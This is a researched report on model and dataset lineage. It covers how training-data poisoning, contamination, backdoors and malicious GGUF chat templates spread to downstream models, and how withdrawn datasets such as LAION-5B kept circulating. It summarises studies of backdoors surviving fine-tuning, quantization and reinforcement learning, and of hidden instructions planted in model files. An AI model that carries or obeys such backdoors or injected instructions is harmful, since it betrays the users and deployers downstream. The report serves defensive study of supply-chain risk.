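# Warning downstream users when an AI model or training dataset proves flawed

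## What is model lineage, and what must an upstream alert do?

An AI model is a set of files containing mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training program repeatedly runs the model on examples from a dataset and adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs better match the examples. Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that few organisations attempt it. Most other developers modify a released model or train on data that an existing model produced.

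A model's lineage is the record of the models and datasets it came from and the operations that produced it. Its sources are upstream, and anything people later make from it is downstream. Each model, dataset or add-on released along the way is called an artifact. Lineage matters most when an upstream artifact proves flawed. By then the flaw may be in thousands of downstream models whose owners have never heard of its source. An upstream alert is the message meant to tell those owners about the flaw.

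For *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the public record of every model on Hugging Face as of 25 June 2025. Hugging Face is the most widely used model hub (a site that hosts models and datasets for download). It then held 1.82 million models, 540,838 of which had a declared parent. One small language model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, headed a family of 32,554. The longest chain of descent ran to 40 steps. These figures include only the relationships that uploaders chose to declare, so the real families are probably larger.

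### How one model becomes another

Pretraining is the expensive part of building a model. The developer starts with random weights and a very large dataset, which for a language model is mostly text scraped from the web, and trains the model to predict the next fragment of text. According to a taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers, and after that on human judgements of which answers are better.

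Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It takes less compute to freeze the weights and train an adapter, a small file of added weights. In the LoRA method, *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the developer trains only some added low-rank matrices. A layer that used to compute with a weight matrix W now computes with W + UV, where U and V are long and thin. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while U and V at rank 8 hold about 65,000 between them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an adapter works only with the exact model it was built for, and its behaviour on another version is undefined.

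Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so the model fits on a smaller machine but loses some accuracy. Merging combines models without any training. In the simplest version, each weight is a weighted average of the parents' weights, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, so the parents' matrices must have the same shape. The input to any of these operations is called a base model, and the output is called a derived model. In Chen and colleagues' data, 79% of derived models came from fine-tuning (adapters included), 19% from quantization and 2% from merging.

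All of these operations pass weights from parent to child. In distillation, a developer instead trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a finished model, the teacher. The student contains none of the teacher's weights but can inherit its errors. A model that filters or grades training data can also pass on its errors without passing on its weights. In this report, either kind of connection is called a data-mediated link.

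Links through training data are common and easy to overlook. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced four well-documented language-model releases back through papers, dataset pages and code. They verified 350 links in which something upstream, usually a model, had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data, and 28 in which one model took its weights from another. In one chain, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings filtered the dataset FineMath, which was then used to train SmolLM3. SmolLM3's own page does not mention Llama. Four releases is a small sample, and teams that pretrain their own models will naturally have few weight links. The ratio would be quite different among the many fine-tuned models on Hugging Face.

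### An example family

Suppose a lab trains base model B on dataset D. A company fine-tunes B into F. A volunteer quantizes F into Q, and a hospital runs Q on its own servers as private deployment P. The lab also uses B to generate synthetic dataset S, and a university trains model M on S. A hobbyist merges F and M into G.

```
D --> B --> F --> Q --> P
      |     |
      v     v
      S     G
      |     ^
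      v     |
      M ----+
```

The other seven all have D somewhere in their ancestry, so a flaw in D may reach every one of them. (May, because some operations dilute or remove some flaws.)

Suppose the lab discovers the flaw and looks for B's descendants by following the weight links that a hub records. The search finds F, then Q and G, which descend from F. It misses S because S is a dataset, M because M contains none of B's weights, and P because the hospital never published anything.

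G turns up only because it was made from F. If the hobbyist had merged M with an unrelated model instead, G would have stayed hidden too. G also descends from B by two routes. If the hobbyist hears that F is flawed and rebuilds G without it, the new model still contains M and whatever M picked up from S.

### Four kinds of flaw

Poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into training data, and a small number can be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise when there were 250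 doctored documents, but not when there were 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team planted gibberish, which is fairly harmless, because it is easy to measure. But downstream owners most need a warning when a model has a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The hospital could test Q for months without the trigger and see nothing wrong.

A label, the answer attached to a training example, can be wrong without any attack, because both people and models make mistakes. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research on language models, lists poisoned web text and inaccurate model-written labels as separate hazards. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs plain-language questions with database queries, and found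 errors in 372. They corrected the errors and trained five base models on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5–12% lower with the original data.

Dataset builders also copy one another's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that reasoning errors from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reappeared unchanged in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants.

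Contamination is the presence in training data of material that should not be there. Some of it is illegal, and some is merely in the wrong place. If D contains the questions of a public test, for example, B may score well because it has already trained on them. B may still work well, but its score is misleading. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks behind access controls can enter training data indirectly, through aggregated datasets, distillation or continued pretraining. So the university could search S for the exact wording of the test, find nothing, and still train M on paraphrases. Training and testing material overlap heavily. In the graph that Adhikesaven and colleagues built, GSM8K appears in 25 links as a test and in 43 as training material.

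A base model can also have a defect of its own, in its behaviour or in its files. Behavioural defects range from a weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) to a backdoor the publisher deliberately inserted, which NIST calls model poisoning. Files can be defective even when the weights are unaltered. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. That is a tiny share, though a scan can miss techniques it wasn't designed to detect.

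All five used GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that assembles the text the model reads. The attackers rewrote the templates to add instructions that the user never sees. In two of the files, they also hid a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. Defects like these spread differently from a poisoned dataset. A fine-tuner who copies the template also copies the hidden instructions, but text that the model generates for a synthetic dataset will not contain the trojan.

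### From flaw to repair

An alert helps only if somebody identifies the flawed artifact, finds its descendants and reaches their owners. Each owner then has to decide whether the flaw affects them and, if so, make the repair.

Identifying the artifact is often difficult. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that a paper may refer to "Olmo 3 32B" where its code names one particular checkpoint, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that quantized copies circulate under the original's name. A hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies exact copies. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's models by 29 November, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models for local use. The German site had matched the two copies by hash. But quantizing F produces a new file,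 Q, and Q's hash doesn't show that F was its parent.

Finding the descendants means following the graph forward. Cesarano and Monperrus use "traceability" to mean the ability to list and verify every ancestor and descendant of an artifact. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and no software could then connect the dataset to the models downstream of it. In the survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 54% of those who publish models named information scattered across platforms as a main barrier to tracing lineage, and 45% of those who reuse models named undocumented base models. Bills of materials, machine-readable lists of what a product contains, are one proposed remedy.

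A list of models still doesn't identify the people who use them. Hugging Face could count 2,428 downloads of the malicious files, but the count didn't include contact details, and disabling the pages didn't remove copies already on users' machines. Flaws also often involve several AI systems, but reports rarely get past whoever first receives them, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a shared reporting system.

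Anything descended from a flawed artifact is suspect but may not be flawed, so its owner has to decide what to do. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but NIST cites research in which backdoors survived downstream fine-tuning. F may or may not still have the backdoor. The risk also depends on which part of a dataset was used. The developers of Olmo 3 took reasoning data that several models had helped produce and kept only the samples that no Llama model had touched. If the university was as selective with S, M may be clean. An alert that only names D doesn't give owners enough information to tell whether they are affected. For a backdoor, the obvious detail to add is the trigger, so that owners can test for it, but publishing the trigger also lets attackers use it.

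Repair can be easy. For example, Düzgün's tool rebuilds a tampered GGUF file without changing the weights. But deleting poisoned documents from D does not repair B. If the lab retrains B, the company has to fine-tune again to get a new F, the volunteer has to quantize again, and the hospital has to install the new Q. Each has to wait for the one before, and any of them may have lost interest in the project years ago.

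Software developers face an easier version of this problem with shared libraries. A library stays a separate part of the program that uses it. It has a name and version number, a package manager can list it, and when its maintainers publish a fix, the application's developer can usually swap in the new version and rebuild. Training data instead spreads its influence across the model's weights, so nobody can open B and point to the numbers that came from 250 bad documents. Nobody can check B by rebuilding it, either. Cesarano and Monperrus note that two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights, while a reproducible software build gives an identical file. Mismatched libraries also tend to crash, whereas a flawed model keeps producing plausible output. Cesarano and Monperrus also claim that software lineage is simpler because each product has a single parent,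 but this is hard to reconcile with their own count of 11,508 packages beneath 48 open-source projects, which shows that software ancestry is complicated too. A few parts of an AI system do behave like libraries. The hospital can replace a chat template without changing the weights. It could also replace an adapter, although one trained for the old B cannot be trusted on the new one.

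## What happened when widely used datasets were found to be flawed?

Dataset creators have withdrawn or corrected many flawed datasets, and in a few cases researchers have traced what users did next. The best-documented cases are image collections whose creators had used people's pictures without consent or had let in offensive or illegal images. These faults are more legal and ethical than technical, but as with technical faults, people who had built on the data needed to hear about the problem and work out whether it affected their own models.

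### Three image datasets withdrawn in 2019 and 2020

In 2016, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset of about 10 million photographs of people described as celebrities. DukeMTMC came out the same year. Its creators used video footage from Duke University's campus to test software that follows people from one camera to the next. In 2019, an investigation called MegaPixels and several journalists reported that many of the people described as celebrities were fairly ordinary citizens, that the people in both datasets had not consented, and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both.

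Both datasets became unavailable in April 2019, according to Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. Microsoft deleted the data and left a website containing only filler text. When the Financial Times asked why, the company answered that "the research challenge is over". Duke's site stopped loading. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but did so in the student newspaper, where few users of the dataset would have looked.

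Tiny Images was a dataset of 80 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which a program had collected by searching the web for words from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. In 2020 two researchers, Prabhu and Birhane, showed that the dataset contained slurs and attached labels such as "rape suspect" to pictures of real people. Its creators took it offline and posted a letter on its webpage. They explained that the pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove all the offensive ones, and asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

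*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared these three cases with three others. Only the Tiny Images team had told users what to do.

| Dataset | Contents | Reason given on its website | Request to stop using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | Small web pictures | Offensive content, impractical to filter | Yes, and to delete copies |
| ImageNet (partly withdrawn) | Labelled photographs | Offensive categories of people | No |
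| MegaFace | Faces from Flickr | Goals met, upkeep a burden | No |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Faces from the web | None | No |
| DukeMTMC | Campus video | None | No |
| HRT Transgender | Links to YouTube videos | None | No |

A researcher who finds a dead link can't tell whether a server has failed, a grant has run out or the data is unfit to use. Removing a dataset without explanation can also remove documents that users still need. MS-Celeb-1M's licence, which allowed only non-commercial research, went offline with the dataset's website. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on the dataset, 18 of them under licences that permit commercial use. Users can no longer consult the official terms to check whether such licensing was ever allowed.

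### How much use continued

Peng and colleagues wanted to know whether the withdrawals had worked, so they counted published papers that used the data. They first listed derivatives, meaning models trained on the original images and datasets that reused or annotated them. In December 2020 they collected papers from the Semantic Scholar index that cited either the original dataset or a well-cited derivative. They found 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC and 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M. The first author then read about a fifth of each set and recorded which data each paper had actually used.

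In that sample, papers from 2020 used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times, and MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses in the first full calendar year after the withdrawals. The real totals are probably higher, because the team kept finding derivatives that weren't on its list and looked only at published research. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal. Many of those papers had passed peer review at the field's most prestigious conferences.

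These counts show that a large amount of use continued after the withdrawal. They don't show that the withdrawal had no effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed up, and some of the 2020 papers presumably report experiments from before April 2019.

How the data reached researchers matters more for alerts than how many times they used it. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were through derivatives, 63 of them through DukeMTMC-ReID. This dataset contains images of individual people cropped from the original footage, and researchers use it to test whether software can recognise the same person in another shot. Someone who had downloaded only DukeMTMC-ReID had little reason to visit Duke's website, so even a notice as clear as the Tiny Images letter could have missed nearly all the people still using the data.

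Deleting the original datasets made surprisingly little difference. The team found no remaining copy of DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still offered its images. MS-Celeb-1M was much easier to get. Somebody had uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, less than two months after Microsoft took it down. Five derived datasets and 20 repositories of trained models were also still available. Yet DukeMTMC appeared more often in the 2020 papers.

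Luccioni and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two very popular test sets based on Tiny Images, stayed in use after Tiny Images was withdrawn. That may be reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. But the field had no process for deciding whether related datasets should stay in use, and left the decision to whoever ran each one.

Identifying a dataset's users from their papers was hard even for Peng and colleagues, who set out to do it. None of the 38 datasets they examined for this purpose had a permanent identifier. In 42 of 446 cases, they couldn't determine from the paper which dataset its authors had used, if any.

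### LAION-5B and the problem of an unpublishable list

LAION-5B is a table of more than 5 billion links to images on the web, each with accompanying text. LAION, the non-profit that made it, distributed only the table, and users ran a program to download the images from the links. LAION could therefore withdraw the table but had no control over the images users had already saved.

Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Tech Policy Press that work on the dataset began in about September 2023. An outside party had noticed suspect content but could not get anyone to act. Thiel searched for child sexual abuse material mainly by comparing image fingerprints. One of the tools, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, computes a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes a picture, so it can recognise altered copies of known images. Thiel also searched for pictures similar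 to those already found and used image classifiers. The resulting study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), reported 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse material.

The researchers first sent the links to child-protection organisations in the US and Canada that could remove the images from the web, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. LAION (2024) later complained that it was the last to hear, learning of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the table before the press reported what was in it. But earlier notice would not have affected copies already downloaded, and the outside party's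 experience suggests that private reports had had little effect.

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, along with the derivatives it knew of and could reach. It later wrote that it had urged everyone using LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links themselves. But the notice LAION (2023) posted on the day of the takedown was much less direct. LAION described the takedown as temporary and cautious, and said that under European data protection law the abuse material "must be deleted immediately", but gave users no way to find that material. Thiel was blunter, advising people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them, Fortune (2023) reported. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse material on their machines, "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

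Neither Stanford nor LAION could publish a list of the affected entries, as a normal warning would, because the list would have been a directory of child abuse images. LAION took eight months to find a way around this, and released a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

For the clean-up, LAION used image fingerprints it had computed in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping in poisoned pictures behind the links. Child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared the lists without opening any of the pictures. It found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008, and judged that most of the others led to pages that no longer existed.

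LAION then removed tens of millions of other links, using an automatic safety score and a keyword filter. This made the update safe to distribute, because users can compare the old table with the new one and delete every entry missing from the new one without learning which were suspected links to abuse material. In the less heavily filtered of the two new versions, about 65 million entries are missing, and only one in roughly 29,000 of those is a suspected link. People who built smaller datasets from LAION-5B can clean them the same way.

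This is probably the best-designed dataset repair in any of these cases, but it covers only material that the organisations knew about by July 2024. It also depends on users hearing about Re-LAION, and a derived dataset that kept the pictures but discarded their links and fingerprints would be harder to match.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Cleaning a dataset of image links doesn't change a model that has already trained on the images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) notes that Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had all used parts of LAION-5B. Thiel's report identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. In December 2023, Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of it for download, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images.

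The company Runway kept offering that version on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, the day before the Re-LAION release. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still public. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". That may be true, but owners of derived models would have learned nothing from the statement about abuse material in the training data. Thiel praised LAION's work on the dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

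Some downstream users got their warning from a stranger on a Hugging Face discussion page. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told anyone still using the model after August 2024 that it was gone and that they should use another, but didn't give a reason. Others probably found out when a program that fetched the model by name stopped working.

Users also put the model back. One copy, under Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, carries a warning that it mirrors a "now deprecated" original and has no connection with Runway. The warning doesn't mention why Runway deprecated it. Another user uploaded what Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page describes as an archival copy. For somebody whose software had just broken, these copies were a convenient fix, and switching to one would have restored exactly the model that Thiel wanted withdrawn. (How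 hubs record deleted base models is a separate matter, as is how much of a training flaw survives in a descendant.)

### Corrections that leave the old version in use

Creators can correct wrong labels or a bad description without withdrawing a dataset, but the old version then tends to stay in circulation. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes German Credit, a collection of bank records dating from 1994 in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a long-established archive of test datasets. The task is to sort customers into good and bad credit risks. The documentation mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight variables. For housing, it gave the tenants' code to home-owners and the home-owners' code to people who live rent-free.

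A model trained on the raw codes would predict just as well, because training doesn't depend on what the codes mean. But anyone who used the data to check whether home-owners are safer borrowers was getting an answer about tenants. The researcher Groemping traced the papers that described the data's origins, worked out the right codes and in 2019 donated a corrected dataset under a new name, South German Credit. The new name keeps the versions apart, but someone who already has the old file, or searches for it by its familiar name, may never come across the correction. Even so, researchers have used the 1994 version widely.

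Iris is a table of flower measurements that is a standard test for classification programs. Several versions with slightly different numbers have circulated under that name, so accuracy figures from different papers may not be comparable. In 2019, the creators of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, removed more than 600,000 pictures of people in offensive categories. Luccioni and colleagues report that unaltered copies are still circulating.

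Sometimes the only correction is new advice about how to use the dataset. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face recognition test from 2007, was given a disclaimer in 2019 against using it to conclude that a product is fit for commercial purposes. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems whose makers were advertising their scores on it.

Corrections to a dataset don't automatically carry over to other datasets that reuse its data. Land and Bikel found that errors from GSM8K reappeared in later benchmarks, so each of those benchmarks needs its own repair, by someone who knows where the questions came from.

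### Personal data in DataComp CommonPool

The withdrawal of LAION-5B raised the question of whether other datasets drawn from the same part of the web had the same flaws. DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, contains 12.8 billion links to images with captions. Its curators acknowledge that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. They applied their own filters for sexual content, so the links that LAION later removed may or may not be in CommonPool.

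Hong and colleagues audited the dataset for personal data and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. The curators had supplied a tool that blurs faces as users download the images, but the team estimated that it misses at least 100 million real faces. The curators had warned that the dataset very likely contained sensitive data, but they couldn't tell users where it was or that the blurring missed so many faces.

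There is no good way to warn the people affected by these findings. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024, though the total also covers smaller subsets and presumably many repeat downloads. The curators intended CommonPool for academic research, but its licence doesn't forbid commercial use, and some people asking for help on its code page said they were downloading it for a company. Because companies often keep their training data secret, Hong and colleagues couldn't establish whether any popular commercial model had been trained on it.

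Individuals who want their data removed face a similar problem. Hugging Face offers a tool for searching the dataset and opting out, but people are unlikely to think of using it unless they already suspect they are in the dataset. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Even a successful request changes only the table of links and doesn't affect earlier downloads.

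Hong and colleagues argue for dealing with such problems at the "root", the dataset, because this may be more effective than dealing with the "leaves", the many models trained on it. This works well for future downloads, but for a dataset that people have already downloaded so often, somebody still has to find the models trained on it.

### Deprecation notices

Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. It centres on a deprecation report, in which the creators explain why they are withdrawing the dataset, how and when they will cut off access, and how to appeal. They would also list derived datasets that may need to be withdrawn, information that users of DukeMTMC-ReID lacked. Conferences would ask authors to confirm that they had used no deprecated data.

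Deleting a dataset can hinder later researchers, who may need the data to understand what models learned from it. The report would therefore state who can still access the data and for what purposes. In the proposal's worked example, a lab withdraws a fictional dataset of six million faces but keeps a copy for people who audit systems for fairness. The lab also asks another site that hosts the data to remove it within 30 days and leave a note linking to the report.

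The report would need a permanent location. Luccioni and colleagues suggest giving every dataset a DOI, the kind of fixed identifier that journals give to articles. The DOI stays the same when its owner updates the information attached to it, so a reader who follows an old citation could find the report even after the data has been removed. At the time, only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a DOI. A central repository would collect the reports so that users could check a dataset's status in one place.

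The fictional lab can also email everyone who downloaded its faces, because it asked each of them for a university address. A lab that offers open downloads has no such list. LAION has moved toward collecting this information since 2023, and now requires people who want Re-LAION-5B to submit details of their affiliation. That should let LAION contact them if it finds another flaw, though it still couldn't reach people who get the data second-hand.

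Creators might not report flaws because a frank report could amount to an admission of legal liability. Luccioni and colleagues accept that some creators would have to be vague about legal reasons. Dataset creators also told Peng and colleagues that their work already earns little credit, and that a duty to maintain old datasets would make it even less attractive.

Repositories have adopted parts of this. By October 2024, Hugging Face and Kaggle were issuing DOIs, and Papers with Code, a catalogue of research datasets, had put a prominent warning on its page for Tiny Images. But Longjohn and colleagues found still no standard process, and creators were announcing withdrawals in news articles, in conference papers and on personal websites. A label alone may have little effect. Papers with Code had also marked MS-Celeb-1M as withdrawn, and the label had spread to Google's dataset search, but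 researchers kept publishing papers that used the data.

A later proposal, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), focuses on benchmarks, where a warning is easier to act on. It points out that developers of advanced models mostly use benchmarks for testing, not training, so they can run a replacement test on an existing model straight away. The fault may also affect only part of a test. One audit it cites found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but in 57% of those examined in the virology section. A notice could withdraw only the virology questions and explain how to read old scores.

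San Joaquin and colleagues propose that creators post the notice wherever they first published the benchmark and contact important users directly. They also want outside bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office, to be able to publish lists of deprecated benchmarks. Some benchmarks have no active maintainer to write a notice, and AI companies have little incentive to retire a test on which their models do well.

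## Which flaws pass from a parent model or dataset to its descendants?

A warning about a flawed model is useful to the owner of a descendant only if the descendant may have inherited the flaw. The likelihood of that depends on the kind of flaw and on how the descendant was made. An 8-bit copy has almost the same weights as the original, so it usually has the same flaws. A student model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's flaws only under certain conditions. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and much of it concerns flaws that researchers planted so that they would know what to look for.

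### Common weaknesses in 105 pairs of models

Chen and colleagues tested 105 pairs of parent and child models from Hugging Face, choosing ones that people download a lot. They measured three weaknesses in each model. For hallucination, they used 10,000 news passages and an automatic judge of whether the model's output was faithful to the passage. For jailbreaks they used 520 harmful requests. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in the material a model is processing override what the user asked for, and they had 4,900 test cases for that. Each test gives a rate between 0 and 1, and the team subtracted the parent's rate from the child's. (Their printed formula for hallucination counts the faithful outputs, presumably by mistake, since they treat a high rate as bad.)

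Fine-tuning accounts for 75 of the pairs. The numbers below are median changes, with the range in brackets, excluding outliers. A positive number means the child was worse than its parent.

| Fine-tuning method | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, on labelled examples | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | 0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
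| Adapter | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or undocumented | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Adapters changed very little, as one would expect when the parent's weights stay frozen. Full fine-tuning made prompt injection considerably worse, so an owner who looked only at the parent's results would have been too optimistic. Chen and colleagues also warn that full fine-tuning amplifies jailbreaks, and it did in some pairs, but the median fell slightly.

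To test quantization, the team compared four parent models with their 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions mostly behaved like the parent. At 2 bits, hallucination generally rose, while jailbreaks and prompt injections often became much less successful, especially in the two smallest models. (The claim in the paper's introduction that jailbreaks increase at 2 bits contradicts its results.) The drop doesn't necessarily mean the models became safer, because a model badly damaged by compression may be unable to follow a malicious instruction.

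The remaining pairs come from eight merged models. The merged models' rates were usually close to those of either the best or the worst parent, rather than in between, even though simple merging averages the parents' weights. Two of them hallucinated about as little as their better parent, and another about as much as its worse one. So if the hobbyist in the example family knows that F is easy to jailbreak, they can infer little about G.

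Four quantized families and eight merges are small samples. The tests also covered only direct parents and children, apart from six longer chains that showed mostly the same patterns. More importantly, similar rates don't prove inheritance, because two unrelated models may be equally easy to jailbreak. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that jailbreaks developed against a pretrained model worked better on that model's fine-tuned descendants than jailbreaks developed against unrelated models did.

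### Backdoors after further training

A backdoor has a definite origin, so researchers can plant one and track it from model to model. Inherited hallucination is harder to trace because nearly every model has some tendency to hallucinate.

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in pretraining experiments that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. When they then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A company that mixes a small flawed dataset into a large clean one therefore can't count on the clean data to dilute the flaw.

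Clean training after the poisoning weakens a backdoor. The team gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded at different rates depending on how the team had mixed in the poison. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The team didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

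A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models in three stages, using only clean data, to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command.

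In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of test prompts after the first clean stage and on 92.7% after the last. With a different kind of trigger, it worked on only 13.1% and 10.5%. The more effective trigger worked less often in smaller models, with final rates of 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest.

Before the clean training, the success rate was low because the models hadn't learned the chat format that the test used. Someone who tested only the base model would have found little sign of the backdoor that became obvious in its descendants. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

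Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor in a finished model survives further training by a developer who downloads it. In coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, the backdoor initially worked every time. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time, respectively. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one point is a single case. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

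These results are closer to Hu and colleagues' 92.7% than they look. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if the backdoor worked at least once, whereas Zhan and colleagues gave it one try. If a backdoor works 8% of the time and the tries are independent, it will work at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time. So even if fine-tuning greatly weakens a backdoor, an agent that often encounters the trigger can still be unsafe.

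Quantization offers less protection. Backdoors worked more than 90% of the time in every quantized version tested for *Quantization Blindspots* (2025). A child can even have a flaw that its parent doesn't show. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized. In a translation model, the measured rate of the relevant errors rose from zero to as much as 85%, depending on the quantization method. The company in the example family could test F thoroughly, find nothing, and wrongly assure the hospital that Q is safe.

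There is less evidence about merging. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can use one parent to compromise a merged model. Because that attack was designed to exploit merging, the research doesn't show how often an ordinary backdoor in F would still work in G.

A backdoor can also pass from a teacher model to a student that never sees a poisoned example. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates this with image classifiers, where the student learned from the teacher's answers about clean pictures. The backdoor transferred only if those pictures partly activated it in the teacher, and the researchers had designed it with this in mind. Conventional backdoors are nearly inactive on clean pictures, which leaves the student little to copy. The same design also produced backdoor behaviour in small, adapter-like modules trained on top of a larger model.

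### Unsafe files

Defects in a model's files spread differently, because they depend on which files the next developer copies. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because loading them could run hidden code. Only 136 of these models had declared children. The database had flagged 43 of the 419 children, or about 10%.

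The true share may well be higher. Of one popular text classifier's 24 children, most had never been scanned. Four had moved to a safer file format, and the others had kept the parent's, which can contain malicious code but doesn't always. However, most flagged models with a declared parent had an unflagged parent. Unsafe files therefore often seem to arise independently of the parent, so finding the parent safe wouldn't show that the child is safe.

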